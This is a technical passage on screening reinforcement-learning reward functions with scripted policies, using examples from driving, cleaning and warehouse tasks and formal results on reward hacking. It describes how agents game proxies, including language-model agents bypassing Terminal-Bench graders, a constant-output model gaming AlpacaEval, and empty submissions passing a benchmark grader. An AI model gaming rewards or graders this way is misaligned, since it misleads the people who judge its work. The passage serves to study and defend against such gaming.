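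A one-step greedy policy tries every available action in a copy of the simulator and takes the one with the highest immediate proxy reward. It can find an exploit the designer never thought of, provided the exploit raises the proxy reward immediately. However, its behaviour changes with the weighting, so the designer can't reuse its totals. The designer can instead run it under a few weightings and keep those runs as fixed policies. Looking one step ahead can be effective. *An Empirical Study on the Power of Future Prediction* (2024) replaced a learning agent with a rule that always took the action with the highest predicted next reward. The rule reached the highest rewards fastest in all the study's tests on PopGym, a suite of tasks with hidden information. However, it relied on a learned prediction model, and the study was not about gaming.

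Finally, an oracle policy uses information that the real agent will not have, so it can show the most reward an exploit could collect. (In work on benchmarks, "oracle" usually means the reference solution instead.) Suppose the designer worries that the drone will photograph cracks and never file a report. A script with a map of the cracks photographs all 12 and collects 60. No drone can collect more than that from photographs alone, so this exploit can't beat the intended script's 100. It would score higher than the intended script only if the bonus for filing were below 10. This limit is valid only if the oracle carries out the exploit as well as possible. Even if an oracle beats the intended script, an agent without the map might not be able to.

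### Thinking up exploits

Designers can look for exploits by taking each term of the reward and asking how an agent could collect it without doing the task.

If an agent can collect a reward term more than once, it may be able to earn reward by going in a loop. Knox and colleagues describe agents that move in circles, collecting reward for progress and never arriving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that many rewards for autonomous driving measure progress by speed or distance travelled, which a car can collect while driving away from its goal. A script that drives 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back would expose this. It earns 20 points per cycle if the reward is one point per metre travelled, but nothing if the reward equals the reduction in distance to the goal, because the two legs cancel. Rewarding the change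 in a quantity such as distance to the goal is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such a reward, with a correction for discounting, leaves the best policy unchanged.

When a reward subtracts points at every step, an agent can score higher by ending the episode early. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind an obstacle, which may score higher by crashing than by waiting. Knox and colleagues reviewed a reward for driving through a roundabout that subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, in episodes of up to 50 seconds. Waiting behind an obstacle until time runs out loses 50 points, while hitting it within the first second loses about 11. Another reward, for crossing intersections, also subtracts 10 for a collision but only 0.05 per second. Its episodes last at most 60 seconds, so waiting loses at most 3 points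 and crashing scores lower. Crashing would start to score higher than waiting if the limit were raised above 200 seconds.

For terms that depend on a sensor, the designer can list ways to produce a good reading without doing the intended task, such as using the rug in the cleaning grid or blocking the camera. The designer can do the same for terms that depend on what the agent reports about itself, since the agent can report a better number than the true one.

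Some exploits gain speed at the risk of a rare disaster. If haste adds *g* points per episode but has probability *q* of causing a disaster that loses *D* points, it raises the average score whenever *g* is greater than *qD*. Running a hasty script can miss the disasters. If they occur in 1% of episodes, there is an 82% chance that 20 episodes will contain none, and the script will look both fast and safe. It is better to record a normal hasty run and a disaster separately, then average their totals with weights 1 − *q* and *q*.

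### Eight sanity checks for driving rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight checks, which they applied to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in depth. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for driving rewards |
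|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly included shaping; none of the 8 examined in depth discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a risk that people would reject | All 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
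| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward to improve the trained agent | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 |

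The preference check is a screen with two fixed policies, a parked car and a car that crashes halfway. The reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, fails this check. The car gains 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of speed it adds, and it loses 2 for moving fully into the other lane. Knox and colleagues calculate that the penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002, which the car offsets by driving 0.02 millimetres. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501. The parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives safely scores 1,003. The designer would have to raise the collision penalty above 501 for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

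Two rewards passed that check, and both failed on risk tolerance. One of them is the intersection reward, which also gives 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds. It then collects 0.8, a crash halfway collects −10.1, and a parked car collects −1 by the time a 20-second limit runs out. They calculate the success rate *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

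−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*), so *p* = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

A car that crashes on 16% of its trips therefore earns more than one that stays parked. On a route of about 20 metres, the break-even rate is one collision every 110 metres. The most cautious of the nine rewards would still favour a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety isn't a fair standard.)

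The calculation can also set a weight. If the designer wants driving to score higher than parking only when the risk of a crash is below 1 in 10,000, the collision penalty in the intersection reward has to be about 18,000 instead of 10. This requirement is another linear constraint on the weights. It adds information even though it involves a mixture of two policies, because the parked car should score higher than the mixture but lower than one of the policies in it, the successful drive.

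A collision penalty that large might make training fail, because a new agent crashes constantly and may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. A weighting can pass every comparison between scripted policies and still be a poor one to start training with.

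The loophole check starts with bad behaviour that a trained agent has already shown. The designer takes a trajectory containing that behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove it, and compares the two returns. If the bad version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Before training, a designer can make the same comparison with scripts by copying the intended one and adding a single bad habit. The two scripts differ only in that habit, so the difference in their totals shows which terms reward it.

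Knox and colleagues found only one loophole, in the racing game, where the reward encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the track even when a better racing line would have left it. They suspect that trial and error had removed the worse loopholes before publication.

### Whether checking by hand is practical

Abouelazm and colleagues object that this method requires people to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour, which they consider impractical in a domain as complex as driving. They found no other general method for validating driving rewards. They call for an automatic one and suggest starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

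The objection makes it hard to claim that the checks find every exploit, but it is a weaker reason not to use them to find some. One pair of imagined drives was enough to fault most of the rewards, and the calculations fit on a few pages. The generators would also need a driving policy to challenge with the situations they construct, and before training only fixed policies are available. A designer could run the scripts in the generated situations and look for cases where a reckless script earns more reward than a careful one.

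Language models can invent some of the exploits. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues report 4,668 trials in which an agent was prompted to pass a Terminal-Bench task by any available route. Among the 125 tasks without an honest pass, they found four that agents could pass only by bypassing the grader. The full record of 28,801 trials cost $105,933, or less than $4 per trial. This approach works for tasks that a language model can already attempt. It would help much less with a walking robot, where carrying out an exploit can be as hard as thinking of it.

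### Grading empty and constant answers

An automatic grader for language models becomes a proxy reward when someone trains a model on its scores. These graders are easy to test with fixed policies because a fixed policy can be a text file.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited the grader of ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. They gave the grader three prepared submissions. The correct records scored 0.987, as did invented records with a matching description. An empty file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648. The grader compared the number of submitted rows with the number the agent had declared, but never checked the records against the true ones.

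They also ran the opposite test, in which correct records with a contradictory description scored 0.398 less. Inventing the records did not lower the score, so the two tests together show that the score depends on the description instead of the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar check before any run, using simple rules such as "always retry" and "always skip". If opposite rules get the same score, the score can't measure whether an agent chooses well between them.

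Language models used as graders can also fail. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction. This model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers.

### Scoring known bad responses during training

*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to protect companies that train language models on a customer's reward function. The company receives the scores but doesn't control how the customer calculates them, so a harmful function could train the model to comply with dangerous requests.

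For each instruction, the model normally writes 24 responses. The company replaces six of them with responses from another model, which it has trained in advance to comply with harmful requests, and sends the whole set for scoring. It then calculates

δ = mean reward of the known harmful responses − mean reward of the model's own responses

If δ is zero or more, the company flags the reward function for that instruction and reverses the sign of the rewards, so that training pushes the model the other way. The harmful responses come from a policy that counts as fixed because no one trained it on the reward under test. But the model it is compared with keeps changing, and the comparison happens during training, so it doesn't save the compute spent training on a bad reward.

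In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the test missed fewer than 10% of the harmful cases throughout training. They also prove an upper limit on the miss rate, but it is loose. With six harmful responses out of 24, it guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% only if the expected gap is almost as large as the entire range of the reward.

False alarms occurred in up to 75% of the harmless cases at first and became rarer as training went on. An untrained model almost always scores 0 on the harmless tasks, the planted responses usually do too, and the rule flags ties. These false alarms did little damage because reversing the sign of a group of zeros changes nothing. But a designer who discards flagged weightings would lose good ones, since two scripts may tie at zero because the intended one is too weak to earn the reward.

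### Rules for flagging

Suppose the drone's designer adds more terms to the reward, tries three weightings, A, B and C, and rescales each so that the intended script collects 100. The careless script flies fast and reports six cracks, and the exploiter takes photographs but never files a report. The scores in this example are invented.

| Script | True objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
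| Intended | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Careless | 6 | 104 | 30 | 98 |
| Random | 1 | 12 | 20 | 95 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 25 | 94 |
| Exploiter | 0 | 5 | 96 | 97 |

Five plausible rules give five different sets of verdicts. The thresholds are also invented, and "rival" means any script other than the intended one.

| Rule | Flags the weighting if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reversal | a rival scores more than the intended script | flag | pass | pass |
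| Reversal by a margin | a rival leads by more than 5 points | pass | pass | pass |
| Near-tie | a rival leads, or trails by 5 points or less | flag | flag | flag |
| Lift over random | a rival gets at least 90% of the intended script's gain over the random one | flag (105%) | flag (95%) | pass (60%) |
| Correlation | the scores' correlation with the true objective is below 0.5 | pass (0.94) | flag (0.39) | pass (0.88) |

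Strict reversal and correlation disagree about both A and B. Under A, the two productive scripts score far above the three useless ones, so the correlation is high even though the careless script scores highest. An agent in training looks for the highest score, so a mistake at the top probably matters more than correct ordering further down. Under B, the intended script scores highest, but the exploiter is only four points behind. A slightly better version of the same exploit could overtake the intended script, and strict reversal does not flag that risk.

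C looks like a reward with a large constant that every script collects. The constant brings the scores closer together without changing their order, so a near-tie rule measured in points flags the weighting. Measuring the lift over the random script removes the constant, but the lift becomes unreliable when the intended script barely beats the random one, because small errors in either score then change the percentage a lot.

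Requiring the exploiting policy to win by a margin before flagging a proxy protects against sampling error. When the cleaning-grid study ran its hand-coded policies on 20 layouts, the exploiting one finished with a proxy reward of 24.0 and the honest one with 23.9, a lead of only about one standard error. A near-tie rule would flag a proxy with so small a gap, because an exploit is often easier to learn than the task and an agent may settle on it even if it earns no more. A rule that flags only strict reversals would also pass the ComtradeBench grader, where correct and invented records tied exactly. Flagging near-ties does little harm if thousands of weightings still pass, but it may reject all of them if the intended script never wins by much.

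Only the correlation rule requires a numerical value for the true objective. For the other four, the designer only has to rank the intended script above its rivals, which is possible even if nobody can count the cracks. A rank correlation would require a complete ranking of the scripts but no measurements. The risk check requires an acceptable probability of disaster, which people may find harder to agree on than a ranking.

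Whichever rule the designer chooses, it is safer to set the threshold before looking at the scores, because some threshold will pass almost any favourite weighting. *LocusRL* (2026) did this for a reward that a language model assigns to moves in Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. The first version failed. The researchers then changed how the model scored moves and tested it on new game positions, but it failed again. They stopped there and did not find out how an agent trained on either version would have played.

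## What a flag or a pass proves

Sampling error aside, a flag on a weighting proves that the proxy reward and the true objective rank two policies in opposite orders, and testing more policies can't change that. A pass means only that no such pair turned up among the policies the designer tried, so one new policy can overturn it. Neither result shows how the trained policy will behave.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

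Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on ranking reversals. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so one reward may separate two policies that the other scores equally. Two kinds of pair are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The rewards may be equivalent, which means they put all the policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, which means it gives every policy the same return.

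The verdict depends on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least for robots that clean the same rooms every day. Such robots have only eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms, so a designer could compare all 28 pairs, and a pass would prove that the proxy is unhackable for that set.

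### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Suppose the robot now acts at random, cleaning all three rooms on one day in six and doing nothing on the others. It averages 1/3 on the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, and 1/2 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. This ranking reversal makes the same proxy hackable once random policies are included.

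Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with every proxy that isn't trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Their paper's abstract leaves out the equivalent case and says that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if one is constant. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper, gives the full condition that the two rewards are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

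The proof is short if a policy can flip a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result.

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Some policy must then get the highest return under both. Otherwise, the best policy under one reward and the best under the other would form a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy gets the lowest return under both.
2. Mix these two policies by playing the best with probability λ and the worst the rest of the time. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily from the lowest to the highest value under both rewards.
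3. Take any other policy π. At some λ = α the mixture's return equals π's under the first reward, and at some λ = β it equals π's under the second.
4. If α is smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them scores more than π under the first reward and less than π under the second, which is a reversal. If α is larger, the reversal goes the other way. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

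In the cleaning example, the best policy cleans every room and the worst cleans none. The kitchen-only robot scores the same as the mixture at α = 0 on the proxy and at β = 1/3 on the true reward. The robot that cleans one day in six is the mixture at 1/6, halfway between those two values.

Many trained agents choose each action from the current state alone, so they can't remember an earlier coin flip. Flipping a new coin at every step gives a different result. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a hallway, an agent that mixes "always left" and "always right" this way wanders about. For such agents, their proof uses visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, just as it is linear in its feature totals. If a policy takes every action with nonzero probability, small adjustments can shift its visit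 counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some adjustment raises the first return and lowers the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to errors in an agent's model of its environment, reaches the same result by comparing the gradients of the two returns.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. It also holds if we consider only nearly deterministic policies.

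So the designer knows before running any script that almost every candidate weighting has a reversal somewhere. A flag is useful because it identifies which pair of policies is reversed. A reversal between the intended policy and a simple exploit is a reason to worry, but one between two useless policies usually isn't. In the warehouse, the rusher and the idle script alone make every weighting in the rectangle hackable.

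### Finite sets of policies

A screen uses a finite list of policies, which the theorem doesn't cover. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards along the way. At the first point where two policies with different true returns get equal returns, the reward no longer distinguishes between them, but it hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

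They state this for any finite set with at least two different policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so the condition fails for a set with only one intended script and one exploiting script. If those two scripts differ in true value, a proxy can only rank them as the true objective does, reverse them or tie them, and a proxy that ties them is trivial. With three or more scripts, the condition usually holds.

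*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* calls this result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the proxy it supplies is essentially a slightly altered copy of the true reward. The result also assumes the designer can set the reward separately for every action in every state, but a designer using a screen can change only the weights on a few measured quantities. There may be no weights that rank the intended policy first.

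Even when a proxy really is unhackable on the scripts, that doesn't extend to the policies left out.

### A pass that one more policy overturns

At a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the careful warehouse script scores 10 and beats the other three, so the weighting passes. A fifth script, the re-shelver, scans an item, shelves it, takes it down and starts again. It ends the episode with 30 scans, 30 shelvings, no breakages and one item on the shelf, so its proxy score is 33 but its true value is 1.

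Changing the weights doesn't solve this. The re-shelver collects 30a + 30 and the careful script 10a + 9, so the re-shelver wins at every non-negative a. The breakage penalty makes no difference because neither robot breaks anything. Adding one script therefore reduces the share of passing weightings from 17% to zero.

A designer might still hope that stranger weights would work, such as a penalty for scanning or for shelving. They can't. Suppose someone chooses a robot at random before each episode: the re-shelver with probability 0.3, the rescanner with probability 0.025 and the idle script otherwise. The average totals are

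- scans: 0.3 × 30 + 0.025 × 40 = 10
- shelving events: 0.3 × 30 = 9
- breakages: 0

which are exactly the careful script's totals. Under any weighting, then, the careful script's return is an average of the returns of these three useless robots, and it can't be higher than all of them. The mixture's true value is only 0.3, compared with 9 for the careful script. The three measured quantities don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

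This is what Pan and colleagues call an ontological error, and the remedy is to measure a different quantity. If the reward also subtracts 1 each time the robot takes an item down, the total is shelvings minus removals, which equals the number of items in place if the shelves start empty. The re-shelver's score then falls from 33 to 4, and the careful script still scores 10.

A linear program can run the same check on any set of scripts by looking for a mixture of the other scripts that reproduces the intended script's totals. If such a mixture exists, no weighting ranks the intended script strictly first. Otherwise, at least one weighting does, though some of its weights may have the wrong sign for the task. This check is worth running before any search over weights, since it can show that no weighting will work.

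### A flag on a reward whose best policy may be good

With the removal penalty kept and a = 0.35 and b = 3, the rescanner scores 14 on the proxy and the careful script scores 12.5, so the screen flags the weighting. But the careful script is slow, and a faster robot that works just as carefully might make 20 scans and shelve 18 items without breaking any. It would score 25 on the proxy and 18 on the true objective, the highest of any robot on both (the re-shelver scores 11.5 on the proxy). If training produced that robot, the designer would have been wrong to discard the weighting.

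The same thing happens with the published CARLA driving reward, which ranks crashing halfway through a route above staying parked, but ranks arriving safely above both.

The faster robot doesn't prove that the warehouse weighting is safe from gaming either. A rescanner that managed 72 scans would earn 25.2 and take the lead again. Whether the policy that maximises the proxy is good depends on the most that each kind of behaviour could earn, and the scripts give only a lower limit on that.

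### When a flag does prove that the best policy is bad

To turn a flag into a proof, the designer needs an upper limit on what good behaviour can earn. Call a policy acceptable if its true return is at least some threshold τ. Let U be a number that no acceptable policy's proxy return can exceed. If an exploiting policy E scores more than U on the proxy, then

J_proxy(best policy) ≥ J_proxy(E) > U

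and the best policy under the proxy can't be acceptable. The designer doesn't need to know what that policy is. The argument also covers every other policy that scores at least as much as E, so an agent doesn't have to reach the optimum to be unacceptable. An agent that training leaves short of E's score may still be fine.

The hard part is finding U, which has to hold for acceptable policies that nobody has written, including ones that complete the task and then exploit the reward in the time left.

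In the warehouse, suppose a policy is acceptable if its true value is at least 5. Suppose also that an episode has time for at most 40 scans, that fetching and placing an item takes at least as long as one scan, and that 20 items arrive. A robot that ends with n items in place then has time for at most 40 − n scans. Its proxy score, with the removal penalty, can't exceed

a(40 − n) + n = 40a + n(1 − a)

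An acceptable robot must have n between 5 and 20, since breakages only lower its true value. If a is below 1, the limit is highest at n = 20, so U = 20a + 20. This is more than the rescanner's 40a, so the flag proves nothing about the best policy. If a is above 1, the limit is highest at n = 5, so U = 35a + 5. This is less than 40a, so the flag is conclusive. At a = 2, for example, the rescanner collects 80 and no acceptable robot can collect more than 75.

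The rescanner causes the screen to flag weightings starting at a = 0.3, but these flags aren't conclusive until a passes 1. The original search only went up to a = 1, so by this test none of its rescanner flags would have proved that the best policy was bad.

In a very small environment, the designer can calculate U exactly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that finding the best policy is a linear program over visit counts. If the true objective is also a sum of rewards for individual steps, the requirement that its return be at least τ is one more linear constraint, and the program's maximum is U. But this requires a full table of how every action changes every state, and about as much work as solving the task. In larger environments, the designer has to derive U from limits such as episode length and the number of items, which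 tends to make it too high. An overestimate of U makes fewer flags conclusive, but it never makes a flag conclusive by mistake.

The choice of τ determines what a conclusive flag proves. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that theoretical work often compares performance with the best possible, which can't separate a mediocre result from a harmful one. They propose using the return when nobody deploys an agent as a baseline, and count anything below it as detrimental. They add a second reference point for catastrophe, because minor harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, also falls below the baseline. In the warehouse, the idle script is a reasonable stand-in for having no robot, and its true value is 0. The rescanner's true value is also 0, so it is useless but harmless, while the rusher's is −3, which is worse than having no robot.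 With τ at 5, a conclusive flag proves that the policy with the best proxy score has a true value below 5. Proving that this policy does harm would require an exploiting script that falls below the baseline and outscores every harmless policy on the proxy.

### If the definition condemns nearly every proxy

An obvious objection to the strict definition is that almost every proxy fails it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call it "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies*. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, and write that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice.

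They think the main problem with the definition is its symmetry. It counts behaviours that earn little proxy reward and a lot of true reward, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The kitchen-only robot is a harmless reversal of this kind. Simple behaviours are an exception because they could appear early in training, when the proxy reward is still low. The designer might see good results, come to trust the proxy, and then watch the true reward fall as training continues.

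Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the definition. One ignores a reversal unless the true returns differ by more than some ε. The other counts misranked pairs and gives more weight to the policies that training is likely to pass through, which would require a model of training that nobody has. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the ε rule to errors in a model of the environment and requires both returns to differ by more than ε.

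It seems right that a designer shouldn't use the strict definition as a pass mark, since no realistic proxy would meet it. The theorem still implies that no list of scripts, however long, can certify a proxy that isn't equivalent to the true objective. A screen avoids rejecting every realistic proxy by comparing only a few pairs of policies that the designer has reason to care about, so its verdicts are only as relevant as those pairs.

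### Comparing the best policy with a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the strict definition with one that depends on a base policy, an existing way of doing the task. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under behaviour they can picture. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Their definition therefore requires a positive correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets a lower true return than the base policy.

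A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward offers little protection by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model trained on a learned reward, and the tomato-watering gridworld. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward, but unrestricted training on the proxy led to a lower true return than the base policy's. In the traffic simulator, the median true return was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy, which imitates human drivers. Several of these environments were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate how often correlated proxies fail.

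This can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the base policy is the careful script, and the proxy is the original one with a = 0.1, b = 1.5 and no removal penalty. Let the true reward be 1 at each step where the robot puts a new item in place. In a 100-step episode, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the script's steps is about 0.99. The script never takes an item down, so this correlation gives no information about what happens when a robot does.

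Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true return of any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy visits:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy in average reward per step, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The χ² term measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. It equals the average, over the new policy's steps, of how often the new policy makes each step divided by how often the base policy does, minus 1.

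Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy improves the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 6.25, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6 × 2.5) / 0.8, or about 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, the formula gives −0.5, so the policy might be worse than the base policy. Liu and colleagues derive the worst case over all rewards with the same correlation, which gives a slightly better guarantee of 0.7 in the first case. They also point out that the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be where the base policy never goes, which is the problem with judging the re-shelver against the careful script.

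To use this standard, a designer needs a base policy, its true return, and the true reward on enough of its steps to estimate r. A screen with a competent intended script can supply all of these if the true objective can be scored step by step. It can't supply the policy that maximises the proxy, because finding that policy normally requires training. A conclusive flag makes finding it unnecessary. If τ is the base policy's true return and an exploit scores above U, the policy that maximises the proxy must have a lower true return than the base policy, so a correlated proxy is hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

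It is also possible to prove that a proxy is not hackable relative to a reference policy, unlike under the strict definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves this for the proxies its method repairs.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Karwowski and colleagues study a different failure, in which the true return first rises and then falls as an agent gets better at the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

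A policy's visit counts define a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return increases steadily as its point moves in that direction. A proxy's error is the angle between its direction and the true reward's, after removing from both any component along which no policy can move. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

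A two-dimensional version shows why the true return can rise and then fall. Suppose policies differ only in the amount of useful work y, which can't exceed 1, and wasteful activity x, which can't exceed 3. The proxy is x + y and the true objective is y − x/2, so the angle between them is about 72°. An agent starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. It first goes diagonally to (1, 1), and its true return rises from 0 to 0.5. Useful work is now at its limit, so the agent can only increase the proxy by adding waste. As it moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the proxy return rises from 2 to 4 and the true return falls to −0.5.

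In general, the true return rises at first if the angle is less than 90° and the agent starts away from the faces of the polytope. Each time the path meets a face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return. A smaller angle makes this less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove a result that a designer could apply to a pair of fixed policies. Suppose the proxy scores B above A, and the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. There is a true reward within that angle that ranks A above B exactly when

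(B's proxy lead over A) / (distance between their visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector)

In the two-dimensional example, going from (1, 1) to (3, 1) gains 2 points of proxy reward over a distance of 2, a rate of 1. The proxy's vector has length √2, so a reversal is possible if θ is above 45°, and one does occur at the actual angle of 72°. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also gains 2 points, but over a distance of √2, and no angle below 90° allows a reversal. So a large proxy lead is more trustworthy when it comes from a small change in behaviour.

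This test doesn't require the true return of either policy, but it does need their visit counts, which are much more detailed than feature totals. Karwowski and colleagues say that estimating these counts from runs may be resource-intensive and noisy. The designer also needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle. If the true reward can be measured slowly, such as by expert judgement, a sample of those measurements can provide an estimate. Otherwise, θ reflects how much the designer trusts the proxy, and the guarantee fails if θ is too small.

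Their experiments give some idea of how often a hackable proxy is harmful to optimise. The training runs used small gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, with a range of proxies between the true reward and an unrelated one. Nearly all of these proxies are hackable under the strict definition, but the true return dropped as optimisation increased in 19.3% of the experiments. The rewards were random, so this figure is weak evidence about proxies that people design. Stopping training at the point where the theorem first allows a reversal prevented the drop every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

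## Screens that were followed by training

Several studies scored fixed policies on a reward and then trained agents on the same reward, so their results show whether the scores predicted the agents' behavior. Most of these studies tested only a few rewards. The one that searched hundreds of rewards trained agents on every candidate without screening it first.

### The cleaning robot after training

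*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* compared its covering and honest scripts, then trained two agents on one fixed layout. The first agent trained on the proxy alone, and the second trained with an added penalty for gaming. Every episode lasted 40 steps.

| Policy | Layouts | Final proxy reading | Units delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering script | 20 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
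| Honest script | 20 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Agent trained on the proxy | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Agent trained with the penalty | 1 | 23 | 2 |

The covering script led by 0.1 points only because the honest script sometimes ran out of time before reaching the last dirty cell. With a few more steps, both would have scored 24.

The final reading understates how much the reward favours covering. During training, the agent earns the change in the sensor's count at each step, and a discount factor of 0.95 makes early gains worth more. On the invented layout from the first section, both scripts gain 4 points without discounting. With it, the covering script's gains are worth 2.91 and the delivering script's 1.96. A screen that used the training discount would have found a clear reversal. (The study also adds potential-based shaping for approaching the next target.)

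The first agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After 500 episodes it covered two cells and delivered nothing, as expected from the scripts. This was probably easy to predict, since covering dirt takes one action and delivering it takes a long sequence.

### How large the penalty has to be

The second agent lost 2 points for each gaming event. The study counts one event, with a cost of 1, each time the agent covers a dirty cell, and another if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends.

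Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's hands. In all three cases the proxy rises by 1. Delivery also adds 1 to the true reward, while the other two outcomes add 1 to the cost. Over a whole episode, therefore,

proxy gain = deliveries + cost

If the agent loses λ points per event, its return, ignoring shaping and discounting, is

deliveries + cost − λ × cost = deliveries + (1 − λ) × cost

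The break-even penalty is 1. Below that, the agent still gains from every cell it covers. At 1, its return equals the number of deliveries, and at 2, the value used in the study, it loses a point for each cell it covers.

A screen with only the two scripts would have accepted a far smaller penalty. On average, the honest script gained 3.9 points and delivered 3.6 units, so by the identity its average cost was 0.3. It must have run out of time while holding dirt in about three layouts out of ten. With a penalty of λ, the honest script therefore earns 3.9 − 0.3λ and the covering script earns 4 − 4λ, so the honest script scores higher once λ exceeds 0.03. The screen would pass a penalty of 0.5, for example, but an agent trained with that penalty would still gain by covering any dirt it had no time to deliver.

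Discounting weakens the penalty for undelivered units but not the penalty for covered cells. The agent gets the point and the penalty for a covered cell in the same step, so the break-even penalty stays at 1. For an undelivered unit, it gets the point at pickup and the penalty at the end of the episode. If those are at least 14 steps apart, a final penalty of 2 is worth less than 1 at pickup, so the agent gains by picking up the unit even if it never delivers it.

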